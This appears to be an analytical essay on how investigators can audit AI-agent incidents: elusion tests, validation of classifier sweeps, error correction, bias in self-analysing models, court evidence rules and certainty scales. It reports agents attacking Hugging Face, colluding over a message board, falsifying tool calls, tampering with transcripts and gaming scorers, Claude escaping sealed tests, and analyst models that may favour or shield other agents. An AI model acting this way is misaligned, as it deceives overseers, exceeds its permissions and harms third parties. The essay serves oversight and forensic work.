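In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), an early US decision allowing computer-assisted review, the judge approved a protocol that included a check of 2,399 rejected documents.

The same test could be applied to OpenAI's transcripts. If the company launched 20,000 agents and its search returned 1,196, the search excluded 18,804. If an investigator read 300 of those at random and found no relevant agent, the elusion rate could still be 1%, which would mean about 187 missed agents and a recall of only 86%. Reading 1,500 without finding one would limit the missed agents to about 38 and raise the minimum recall to 97%.

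This test could find agents that never posted on the board, if OpenAI had kept their transcripts. Message tracing can reveal an agent whose transcript no longer exists, because its messages remain but match no transcript. An investigator with enough access should therefore use both methods.

Wijk and colleagues ran something close to an elusion test on the board itself by checking a random sample of the roughly 18.8 million cache entries without the "zz" prefix. They found no deliberate messages, though they estimate that over 90% of the entries came from agents cheating on security tasks. They don't give the sample size. If they read 1,000 entries, the upper bound on missed messages would still be about 56,000, nearly as many as the known messages on the board. The transcripts show agents consistently using the "zz" prefix, which makes a hidden exchange on that scale unlikely, but the sample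 alone couldn't rule it out.

### Anthropic's search for past breaches

Anthropic searched a much larger archive for much rarer events. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its models' role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever reached the internet from security tests that were supposed to be sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents spread over six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of them, so Anthropic was right to attempt a full scan.

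The scan missed a fourth incident. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January. To publish quickly, the company had relied on an AI agent's search in July, which overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* also attributes the failure to a missed set of test sessions. The error therefore seems to have been in choosing which transcripts to review. The 141,006 runs counted were those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and the count omitted some runs that had access.

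According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026), Claude reached the internet in a fourth incident, in January, by the same route as in one of the three incidents from July. If Anthropic had listed every test environment with that route open and checked all the runs in each, it might have found the January incident much earlier.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents again and, Anthropic reports, "no other cases of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out less serious cases. The search also couldn't cover tests whose transcripts other organisations held, and Anthropic's assessment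 excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but four successes out of four are compatible with a search that finds only about 47% of incidents. This was also an easy check of the search, because Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like and all four came from tests built by the same partner. Investigators could make the check harder by planting realistic fictional incidents written by people who didn't design the search.

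An elusion test wouldn't help much here. The first pass rejected about 472 million transcripts. If ten incidents were among them, Anthropic would have to read about 120 million at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Network logs are a more practical check because they record outside connections whether or not a transcript contains a recognisable address. Anthropic conceded in July that it and its partner could have reviewed such logs more thoroughly. Matching each unexpected connection to a test run would also expose any run missing from the archive.

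## Checking the classifiers and AI agents that read the logs

Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts only because it used Claude to read them. METR and Redwood Research had far fewer from the Hugging Face incident, roughly 1,300, but still too many for three people to read. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for the whole set. A model could in principle read the same text in under four minutes at the usage limit OpenAI allowed on the last visit.

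Many of the counts in the investigators' report therefore depend on a model's judgement of what a passage shows. Anyone relying on those counts needs to know how often the model was wrong, and whether it tended to overcount or undercount.

### How the sweeps worked

Wijk and colleagues ran twelve classifier sweeps. In each sweep, a model searched every transcript for one specified behaviour, such as participating in the attack, tampering with transcripts, deceiving humans or trying to warn them.

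GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts one context window at a time (the amount of text a model can take in at once). It listed the passages that best showed the behaviour, explained each one, and rated its importance from 1 to 5 on a scale the researchers had developed with AI help. An analysis agent, also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest. It could search the surrounding transcript or have another agent read the whole transcript. It then wrote a report on how common the behaviour was and described the most notable examples.

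Wijk and colleagues checked passages by hand, but mostly ones an analysis agent had picked out. This let them catch false alarms but gave them much less chance of noticing what the agent had missed. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. The researchers acknowledge that they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent and had no time to read much of the output from three of the twelve sweeps.

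They sorted the message board with pattern-matching rules instead. For example, a message beginning "zzASK" counted as a question or request, and one beginning "zzHOLD" counted as coordination. These rules always put the same text in the same category, and anyone can inspect them. But they depend on the prefixes the agents chose, so a question posted under "zzNOTE" would be misclassified.

Broad rules first picked out possible file fragments, and software then tried to reassemble and decode them, succeeding with 4,489 files. Decoding is the strongest check in the process because random text would almost never decode into a working archive or program.

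The rules categorized about 93% of the board's 1.2 million entries, but nearly all of those were file fragments. The researchers checked samples of messages in the other categories for mistakes. However, analysis agents wrote most of the rules, and the researchers aren't fully confident that the details match what they intended.

### Known errors

The investigators report these problems themselves:

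| What they were looking for | Result | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falsified tool calls | At least 96 transcripts | The sweep missed several known cases |
| Interest in altering transcripts | At least 20% of agents | Looser criteria had given about 50% |
| Agents that considered alerting humans | 10 hits | Only 3 to 6 were real |
| Messages triggered by the scorer | 351 messages | Most were probably false positives |
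| The project each message belonged to | 56 types of work | The classifier confused two broad groups, so the researchers merged them |

An earlier sweep for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and the researchers found them only when they followed up on its results. They then added a sweep for tampering, which missed a falsification by the agent that had founded the message board. They think the classifier missed it because the falsification is complex and happens in background processes. The figure of 96 is therefore a minimum.

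The drop from 50% to 20% came largely from a change of definition. The earlier estimates used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. The later classifier seems to have applied its instructions more narrowly than the researchers intended, and they expect that 20% is too low. Neither figure means much without a definition of "interest", which could range from an agent wondering once whether it could edit its log to spending hours trying. Investigators should publish the classifier's exact instructions beside any such percentage.

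Some agents had set up tripwires, scripts that posted a message when any program read the file containing the flag. If an agent accidentally read its own file, the script could post the same kind of message as it would for the scorer. An investigator can't tell the two cases apart from the text, so better wording would not have fixed the count of scorer messages. The investigator has to check the transcript to see whether the agent had already submitted its answer.

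GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model, assigned messages to projects. It often confused attempts to trick the scorer with attempts to tamper with logs. The researchers were right to merge the two groups, since one reliable broad category is more useful than two unreliable narrow ones. But they did this work at the last minute and never checked how much surrounding text Terra had received.

The analysis agents made cruder mistakes too. One left a large amount of data out of an early draft figure, and another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

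Tests on earlier models found similar weaknesses. In *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues asked models to find and classify the errors in 148 agent transcripts that people had already annotated. The best model scored 11%. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave models the logs of tasks that groups of agents had failed. The best method identified the agent responsible 53.5% of the time, but the step that caused the failure only 14.2%.

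Newer models are much more capable, so these percentages don't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between naming the agent and finding the step still matters to investigators, because a claim about which agent made the decisive move needs more human checking than a claim about which agents were present. METR also reported poor judgement by AI agents in its *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in 2026, and Wijk and colleagues cite that report when they describe the same problem in their own work.

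### Correcting a count for errors

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends partly on how common the behaviour is, so a classifier that works well for a common behaviour can produce mostly false alarms for a rare one.

If investigators know the sensitivity and specificity, they can correct a measured rate. The flagged cases are the real ones the classifier caught plus the false alarms:

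measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test* (1978):

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The sweep for the Hugging Face attack flagged about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents as participants, or 58.3%. Wijk and colleagues published no sensitivity or specificity for it. If, for illustration, the sensitivity were 0.90 and the specificity 0.95, the true rate would be (0.583 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 62.7%, which is about 750 agents. The sweep would have missed about 75 participants and wrongly flagged about 22 other agents.

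| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected number of participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | About 750 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | About 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | About 610 |

The same 700 flags are compatible with all three rows. In each row, more than half the agents took part, so that conclusion is fairly safe, but the exact number is much less certain than a count of 700 makes it look.

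Rare behaviours are harder to count. Suppose five of 1,300 transcripts show a behaviour and the classifier has a specificity of 99%. It will wrongly flag about 13 of the other 1,295. Even if it catches all five real cases, only 28% of its flags will be correct, and with a sensitivity of 90% the share falls to 26%.

The sweep for agents that considered alerting humans did better. Four to seven of its ten hits were false. If each hit came from a different transcript, its specificity was between about 99.5% and 99.7%. The published figures don't show its sensitivity, which matters more for the claim that agents almost never considered telling anyone. Investigators can read every hit when there are few, so they should spend most of their effort looking for missed cases.

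Investigators also have to measure a classifier's errors in the same units as the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol judged separate context windows, but the report counts agents. If a classifier has a specificity of 99% for each window, an innocent agent's transcript fills 20 windows, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is about 18%. An investigator who tested the classifier only on single windows would therefore badly underestimate how many innocent agents it flags, though follow-up checks can remove many of those flags.

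The correction also assumes that error rates are the same for every kind of case, which is doubtful for concealment. The sweep for falsified tool calls probably caught obvious tests more often than skilled falsifications, so sensitivity measured on those tests would overstate how thorough the search was.

### Building a validation set

Investigators can measure these error rates with a validation set, which is a sample of passages that people label by hand so that their labels can be compared with the classifier's. Before labeling begins, investigators should write down what counts as a case, including borderline examples. Two people should then label each passage independently, without seeing the classifier's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. The set must exclude any passages used to improve the classifier's instructions, since the classifier will look too accurate on those.

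Investigators should also publish how often the two readers agreed. If the readers agree on only 80% of passages, the definition is too vague for anyone to show that a classifier is 95% accurate.

This work is slow but feasible. A 10,000-token passage takes about half an hour to read, so 200 passages would take each reader about 100 hours. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and could hardly have fitted this in alongside their other work. An eight-week investigation, such as the one METR agreed with Anthropic in September, could include it. Short passages leave out context, though, so readers need to be able to open the rest of the transcript.

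A validation set also has sampling error. If it contained 50 real participants in the attack and the sweep found 45, the estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. With specificity held at 95%, that uncertainty alone would put the estimated number of participants between about 700 and 875. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan and Gladen correction to language models and gives a way to include this uncertainty.

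A random sample may miss rare behaviours, so investigators can plant examples of them. They could use the tools the agents shared on the message board to make realistic falsified tool calls. They should include both subtle and obvious cases, and report the results separately.

Newer statistical methods combine a small number of human labels with machine labels for everything else. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the best known in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. In its simplest form, investigators take the rate the machine found across the whole set and add the average difference between human and machine labels in a random sample:

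corrected rate = machine rate for all transcripts + (human rate in sample − machine rate in sample)

Suppose human reviewers check 100 of the 1,200 agents, chosen at random. The classifier flagged 58 of the 100 as participants, but the reviewers count 62 because the classifier missed six and wrongly flagged two. Adding the difference of four percentage points raises the estimate for all 1,200 agents from 58.3% to 62.3%, or about 750 agents. The 95% margin of error is roughly 65 agents either way, compared with about 115 if the investigators had used only the 100 human labels.

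The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate, though a less accurate classifier makes the interval wider. The human labels must be right and the sample must be random, so passages that an analysis agent chose for the investigators to read can't serve as the sample.

### GPT-5.6 Sol as analyst and participant

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators used the same model to find out what those agents had done. This created a conflict of interest. Anthropic had a similar conflict when it used Claude to search for breaches by Claude.

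A model can be biased towards its own side without any intent to deceive. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models tended to score their own summaries above those of others, even when human judges considered them equally good. In the July investigation, Wijk and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that this made the agents' reasoning look too innocent, or their teamwork too impressive.

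In one example, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The researchers saw no outright lie from either agent, but both accounts were misleading, so asking the same model again is a poor check on its judgement.

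Deliberate deception is harder to rule out. GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly joined other agents in unauthorised activity, and the transcripts it analysed were full of requests to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues warn that reading these requests could have made collusion more salient to the model. They noticed no specific lies, but they aren't confident they would have detected one.

They defend their use of the model by arguing that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. The reading times support this, but it doesn't justify choosing this particular model, which they seem to have used because of the access OpenAI offered.

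The conflict affects some findings more than others. When the model quotes a passage in which an agent plans to attack Hugging Face, a researcher can check the quote against the transcript, and a biased analyst would have had little reason to invent it. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is more vulnerable to bias because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol reporting the deception it found. A model that was too lenient, or that was protecting other agents, would have produced the same result.

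To remedy this, investigators could repeat the most important sweeps with another developer's model. OpenAI might refuse to send raw transcripts to a competitor, but investigators could run a freely downloadable model on machines inside OpenAI's offices. That model might be weaker, but this matters less if they use it mainly to find passages that GPT-5.6 Sol left out.

A second model also helps estimate how many cases both models missed. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol finds 96 falsified transcripts, another model finds 80, and 64 appear on both lists. The second model caught two-thirds of the cases on Sol's list. If it caught the same share of all cases, there are about 120 in total. The two lists contain 112 different transcripts, so both models missed about eight.

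This estimate assumes that the two models make independent mistakes, which is optimistic. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If both models miss the same subtle cases, their findings will mostly overlap and the search will look nearly complete, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

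Investigators can also test whether Sol favours its own transcripts. If Sol missed a larger share of the human-labelled cases in them than in transcripts from HPIM, the attack's main model, that would be evidence of bias. Removing model names before the transcripts are classified takes little effort and is worth doing, although a model may still recognise its own style.

Finally, transcripts might contain instructions that influence the agents analyzing them. Investigators should therefore treat every message as untrusted text, keep the analysis agents off the internet, and prevent them from changing the original files. Investigators should also use separate agents for the first search and the review, with no shared channel the agents could use to coordinate.

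### How forensic examiners test their tools

Examiners who use software to copy or search a disk also need to check their tools, though this is simpler than checking a classifier or an AI agent. NIST, the US standards institute, has a Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme that specifies what each type of tool must do, runs tools on data with known contents, and publishes the results. For example, a tester can check whether a disk copier reproduced every readable sector.

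A language model is harder to certify because its answers can change with the instructions, the model version and the material it reads. Good results on one behaviour don't establish that it can recognise another. A useful test report would therefore cover a specific model, given specific instructions, on a specific kind of transcript. Shared sets of agent transcripts with planted misbehaviour would let investigators compare models before an incident, but investigators would still need a small validation set from the incident itself.

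The field has no agreed standard for this yet. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list evidentiary standards and how to communicate uncertainty among the open problems for investigators who can see only a model's inputs and outputs. The July investigation suggests that investigators with raw transcripts need such standards too.

### Whether a court would accept the results

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges may also consider whether anyone has tested the method and what its error rate is.

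An investigator could probably testify about a transcript they had read and authenticated. The claim that 700 agents took part would be easier to attack, because it depends on a sweep with no published error rate. Courts apply the *Daubert* factors flexibly, so the missing error rate wouldn't automatically exclude the testimony, but opposing lawyers would ask about it.

Rule 702 already covers experts who use AI. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) gives the abstract of an article in which law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that experts must show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable. He sees a gap in the rules when other witnesses repeat a machine's conclusions. For example, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

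Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same evidence from a witness would count as expert testimony. This is meant to prevent a party from avoiding scrutiny by submitting a classifier's output without an expert to defend it. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the proposal exempts simple scientific instruments such as thermometers. Critics still feared that it would cover routine evidence such as location data, and that the need for technical experts would favour wealthy litigants.

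The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposed rule for comment, but decided a year later not to advance it. In June 2026 the parent committee sent the rule back for revision and further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The advisory committee held another expert panel on the rule on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. That distinction is difficult to draw in the July investigation, where AI agents wrote most of the pattern-matching rules but ordinary software can apply them. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching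 toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider AI rules project.

If Rule 707 is revived, investigators who use commercial models could still find it hard to meet. The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts that hearings under the rule will require error rates, validation studies and details of training data. Investigators can produce the error rates and validation studies themselves, but only the developer can supply the training data details. A developer that is itself under investigation could undermine the evidence against it by refusing to provide them.

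Courts have also begun to ask for the instructions that experts give to AI. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a federal case, *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, in which a magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over its expert's prompts, treating them as part of the expert's method. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. In a Texas case, an engineer working for the manufacturer 3M had to explain about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault".

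A sweep's instructions can be slanted in the same way, for instance by telling the model to look for evidence that agents were only trying to pass a test. Investigators' search logs should therefore include the model version and the prompts for searches they later abandoned. Otherwise nobody can tell whether they chose the final wording because it measured the behaviour best or because it gave the answer they expected.

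## Scales for stating how sure an investigator is

An error rate shows how often a method goes wrong over many transcripts, but an investigator also has to state how sure they are about a single event. NIST's *Demonstrating Confidence in the Reliability of Digital Forensic Tools* (2021) notes that digital examiners don't always have error rates to offer a court. It adds that the word "error" causes confusion, because statisticians use it for uncertainty while most people take it to mean a blunder. Investigators often use phrases such as "likely" or "high confidence" instead, which are useful only if readers know whether the investigator is grading the record, the person who supplied it, how strongly the record supports a claim, or the claim itself.

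### Casey's certainty scale

Eoghan Casey, a digital forensics researcher, published a scale for computer evidence in the *International Journal of Digital Evidence* in 2002. He was writing about network activity, such as server logins and router traffic.

| Level | Condition | Casey's term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C0 | The evidence contradicts known facts | Erroneous or incorrect |
| C1 | The evidence is highly questionable | Highly uncertain |
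| C2 | There is only one source, with no protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
| C3 | The sources are harder to tamper with, but the evidence is too thin or has unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
| C4 | The evidence has protection against tampering, or several independent sources without it agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources agree, with small uncertainties such as timing errors | Almost certain |
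| C6 | The evidence is tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain |

Evidence gets a higher grade if it is protected against tampering or if independent sources agree. A log that an intruder could have edited gets C2 on its own, and C4 if an internet provider's records match it. The scale's main advantage is that other people can check these conditions. Casey thought in 2002 that no existing digital evidence deserved C6.

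The main objection is that the conditions describe records, while the terms on the right sound like the probability of a conclusion. A well-protected log can show that someone used an account without showing who used it. In a 2020 revision, Casey changed the scale to grade how strongly the evidence supports one claim over another. Casey makes the same point in the teaching slides *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (2025): examiners don't determine what caused an event, but they can indicate how well the evidence fits different possible causes.

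### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An analyst gives the source a letter and the information a number.

| Source | | Information | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
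| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's competence and past record. The number depends on whether independent sources confirm the information, whether it makes sense, and whether it fits what else the analyst knows. An honest informant with an implausible story might get B5. F and 6 mean only that the analyst has no basis for judging, so they are not the worst grades.

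In practice, analysts struggle to keep the two ratings separate. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied ratings from a US Army exercise in 1968 and found that most paired matching grades, such as A with 1 or B with 2. If analysts rate a report as true just because its source is good, the second rating adds little.

The code also works better for rating people than for rating logs. Investigators can't rate a log on its honesty, and a company's past truthfulness is a weak guide to how truthful it will be about its own failure.

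### Likelihood ratios and the European guideline

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) asks examiners to grade how well the evidence distinguishes between two hypotheses. Its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) uses the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if H1 is true / probability of the evidence if H2 is true

A ratio above 1 supports H1, and a ratio below 1 supports H2. The guideline gives an example of a verbal scale:

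| Likelihood ratio | Support for H1 over H2 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Neither hypothesis favoured |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

How strongly evidence supports a claim depends on the choice of H2. A message in an agent's usual style may strongly support the claim that an agent rather than a person wrote it, without helping to show which agent. The guideline therefore expects examiners to state both hypotheses and the background information they relied on.

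Bayes' rule shows how the ratio should change someone's opinion:

odds of H1 after the evidence = odds of H1 before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an agent's command appears to have created a file, but the file doesn't exist. An investigator estimates that this would happen 90% of the time if the agent had falsified the output, and 3% of the time otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.03, or 30, which is moderate support for falsification.

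Two readers can accept the same assessment of the missing file and still disagree about what probably happened. A reader who began with odds of 1 to 99 (1%) should now have odds of 30 to 99 (about 23%), while one who began with odds of 1 to 4 (20%) should now have odds of 30 to 4 (about 88%).

An examiner should therefore report the ratio and leave the starting odds to whoever decides the case. Those odds depend on evidence outside the examiner's expertise, such as testimony or other logs. An examiner who includes that evidence may cause the court to count it twice, and takes over a decision that belongs to the judge or jury. A ratio of 30 does not mean the odds are 30 to 1 that the agent falsified the output, since for the first reader falsification is still the less likely explanation.

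AI incidents often have no judge to receive the likelihood ratio, so investigators writing for the public usually have to reach a conclusion themselves. They can show how it changes with different starting odds. They should multiply the ratios for two findings only if the findings are independent under each hypothesis. Two such findings with ratios of 30 give a combined ratio of 900, but two accounts of the same log are not independent.

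Critics object most often to the numbers. Nobody has published how often files go missing from agents' containers for innocent reasons, so the 3% above could easily be 1% or 10%, which would change the ratio to 90 or 9. In *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales criticised an expert's use of likelihood ratios for shoe marks because the underlying data were not reliable enough. ENFSI permits ratios based on professional judgement if the examiner discloses their basis. Some digital forensics researchers doubt that anyone can measure uncertainty satisfactorily in their field. Supporters reply that other forensic disciplines already measure it, and that people's difficulty with formal reasoning isn't a fault in the method.

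The verbal scale can also mislead. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) found that people sometimes took weak support for guilt as a reason to doubt it. Less is known about digital evidence. Forensic Focus' *Research Roundup* quotes the researcher Ryser as noting that papers had proposed ways to explain digital traces to courts, but that studies of how examiners explain them in practice seemed to be missing.

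### Intelligence Community Directive 203

US intelligence analysts grade the conclusion itself. Directive 203, whose current version took effect in 2015, sets out seven bands of probability, each with two equivalent terms.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
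| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is a judgement, separate from probability, about the basis for a conclusion, including the quality and amount of information and the gaps in it. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but should have low confidence when they put the chance of a coup at roughly even because they know almost nothing. To keep the two apart, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

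The directive doesn't define high, moderate and low confidence as precisely as it defines probabilities. US intelligence estimates have usually explained that high confidence reflects good information but does not make a judgement certain.

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, showed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) why fixed definitions matter. A 1951 intelligence estimate had called a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

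Publishing a table of definitions isn't enough to make readers interpret the terms as intended. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the directive's terms on 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official bands 32% of the time without the definitions, and 66% of the time when the percentages appeared in brackets beside the words. Making the table available through a link or a pop-up helped little, so an incident report should print the range beside the term each time.

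### The language of the METR and Redwood report

Wijk and colleagues adopt none of these schemes, but much of their wording still shows where a claim comes from.

| Kind of claim | Typical wording | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct observation | "We found", or a plain statement | A command returned the wrong word |
| Inference | "We believe", "we think" | An outside process probably stopped many agents on 12 July |
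| Attestation | "OpenAI stated", "OpenAI attested" | OpenAI has not observed an agent successfully creating a Hugging Face account |
| Unexcluded alternative | "We cannot rule out" | A small part of the activity came from models other than HPIM and GPT-5.6 Sol |

Wijk and colleagues set a good example in how they present their inference about 12 July. They explain that many agents stopped at the same moment, and that they had not seen agents discussing a time when many would run out of budget. They also say that they did not check the ends of the transcripts for signs of a sudden stop, so readers can see why the explanation is plausible and which check is missing. The attestation about accounts needs careful reading, because saying that OpenAI did not observe a success is weaker than saying that no agent succeeded.

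Other phrases are harder to sort. The researchers use "we found" both for passages they read themselves and for counts from classifier sweeps. They use "confirmed" for their conclusion that the rest of the cache held no deliberate messages, though they based that conclusion on a sample. Under the Admiralty code, "confirmed" would require support from another independent source.

When the investigators write "our understanding is", they may be giving an inference or repeating something OpenAI told them. They use the phrase for the important claim that OpenAI's scorer never checked transcripts for cheating, but elsewhere they state the same claim as a fact. A reader can't tell whether they saw the scorer's code or relied on OpenAI's description.

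AI analysts also produce a kind of claim that none of the four schemes was designed for. Wijk and colleagues write that an analysis agent "claimed" many transcripts showed doubt about whether falsified tool calls would fool the scorer. The claim is the agent's, not their own observation or an attestation by OpenAI. The Admiralty code could help because it rates the source and the finding separately. GPT-5.6 Sol might get a C as a source because of its known mistakes, and a number would show whether a person had confirmed the finding.

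"We cannot rule out" covers very different degrees of doubt:

- Agents altering the message board, which the researchers think unlikely.
- Agents deliberately triggering a container reset to erase part of a transcript. The researchers are relatively confident that this didn't happen by 13 July, but can't say the same of the following week.
- GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, which they aren't confident they would have noticed.

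The last case is mostly a problem of confidence, since the researchers had no good way to estimate the probability. Following Directive 203 would make that clear. The word "unlikely" in the first case could also mislead an intelligence analyst, who would read it as a probability of 20–45%, when the researchers probably meant something much lower. They could have written, "Agents very probably did not materially alter the board (80–95%). Our confidence is moderate because we have no transcripts from the week before OpenAI copied it." The percentages are illustrative, but this wording makes it easier to see what further evidence would help.

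### Three findings under two schemes

The grades below illustrate how Casey's 2002 scale and the Admiralty code could be applied. Neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI assigned them. All three findings concern what happened, which is easier to grade than who took part or why.

| Finding | Casey | Admiralty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents put over 70,000 messages and files on the main board by 13 July | C4, probable | B1, usually reliable and confirmed |
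| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool calls | C1, highly uncertain | C2, fairly reliable and probably true |
| OpenAI's switch to a fresh Artifactory on 6 July erased the earlier board, judged only on what OpenAI told the researchers | C2, somewhat uncertain | B2, usually reliable and probably true |

The schemes give the first finding similar grades. The board had little protection against tampering, but the researchers traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the commands that posted them. The published categories add up to about 75,000 messages and files for 7–13 July, so the figure of 70,000 is cautious. Both grades assume that the board and the transcripts are independent. Different systems recorded them, so an agent would have had to tamper with both. But OpenAI held both records, and someone worried about the company's handling of the evidence should count them as one source.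 The grades would then fall to C2 and B2. Neither scheme specifies which kind of independence matters, so investigators should state whose tampering they considered.

The disagreement over the second finding comes from a weakness in Casey's scale. Casey gives signs of tampering in a log as an example of highly questionable evidence, and these transcripts show such signs. But the tampering is what the investigators are trying to prove. The agents' reasoning, which the falsification could not change, and the tools they shared on the board both support the finding that agents falsified results. An examiner using Casey's scale should give the low grade to the falsified results and grade that finding separately.

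The third finding gets a low grade on Casey's scale because it has only one source. It gets a better grade on the Admiralty code because OpenAI's statements to the researchers had generally held up and this claim was plausible. The claim became doubtful once OpenAI reported that it had preserved the old system's storage, although the company may have meant only that the new system started empty. The grades would then drop to about C1 on Casey's scale and B4 on the Admiralty code. An incident report should therefore date its grades and say which evidence they cover.

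Casey's scale was the better warning here because the company's reputation did not raise the grade. The Admiralty code is more useful for interviews, where an investigator may have no record to inspect. Anyone using both should write the grades out in words, since "C2" means "somewhat uncertain" on Casey's scale and "fairly reliable, probably true" in the Admiralty code.

### Anthropic's attribution of an espionage campaign

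In November 2025, Anthropic used the language of intelligence analysis when it assessed "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind attacks carried out with its coding tool, Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the attacks, which Anthropic detected in mid-September. The attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases.

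This wording gives a level of confidence but no separate probability. It also covers both the claim that the group was Chinese and the claim that a state sponsored it. Anthropic's logs could show what the attackers asked Claude to do, and the company estimated that AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign. State sponsorship is harder to establish from such logs and usually requires evidence about the attackers' identities, infrastructure or past operations. Anthropic published little that would let outsiders judge how it reached that conclusion.

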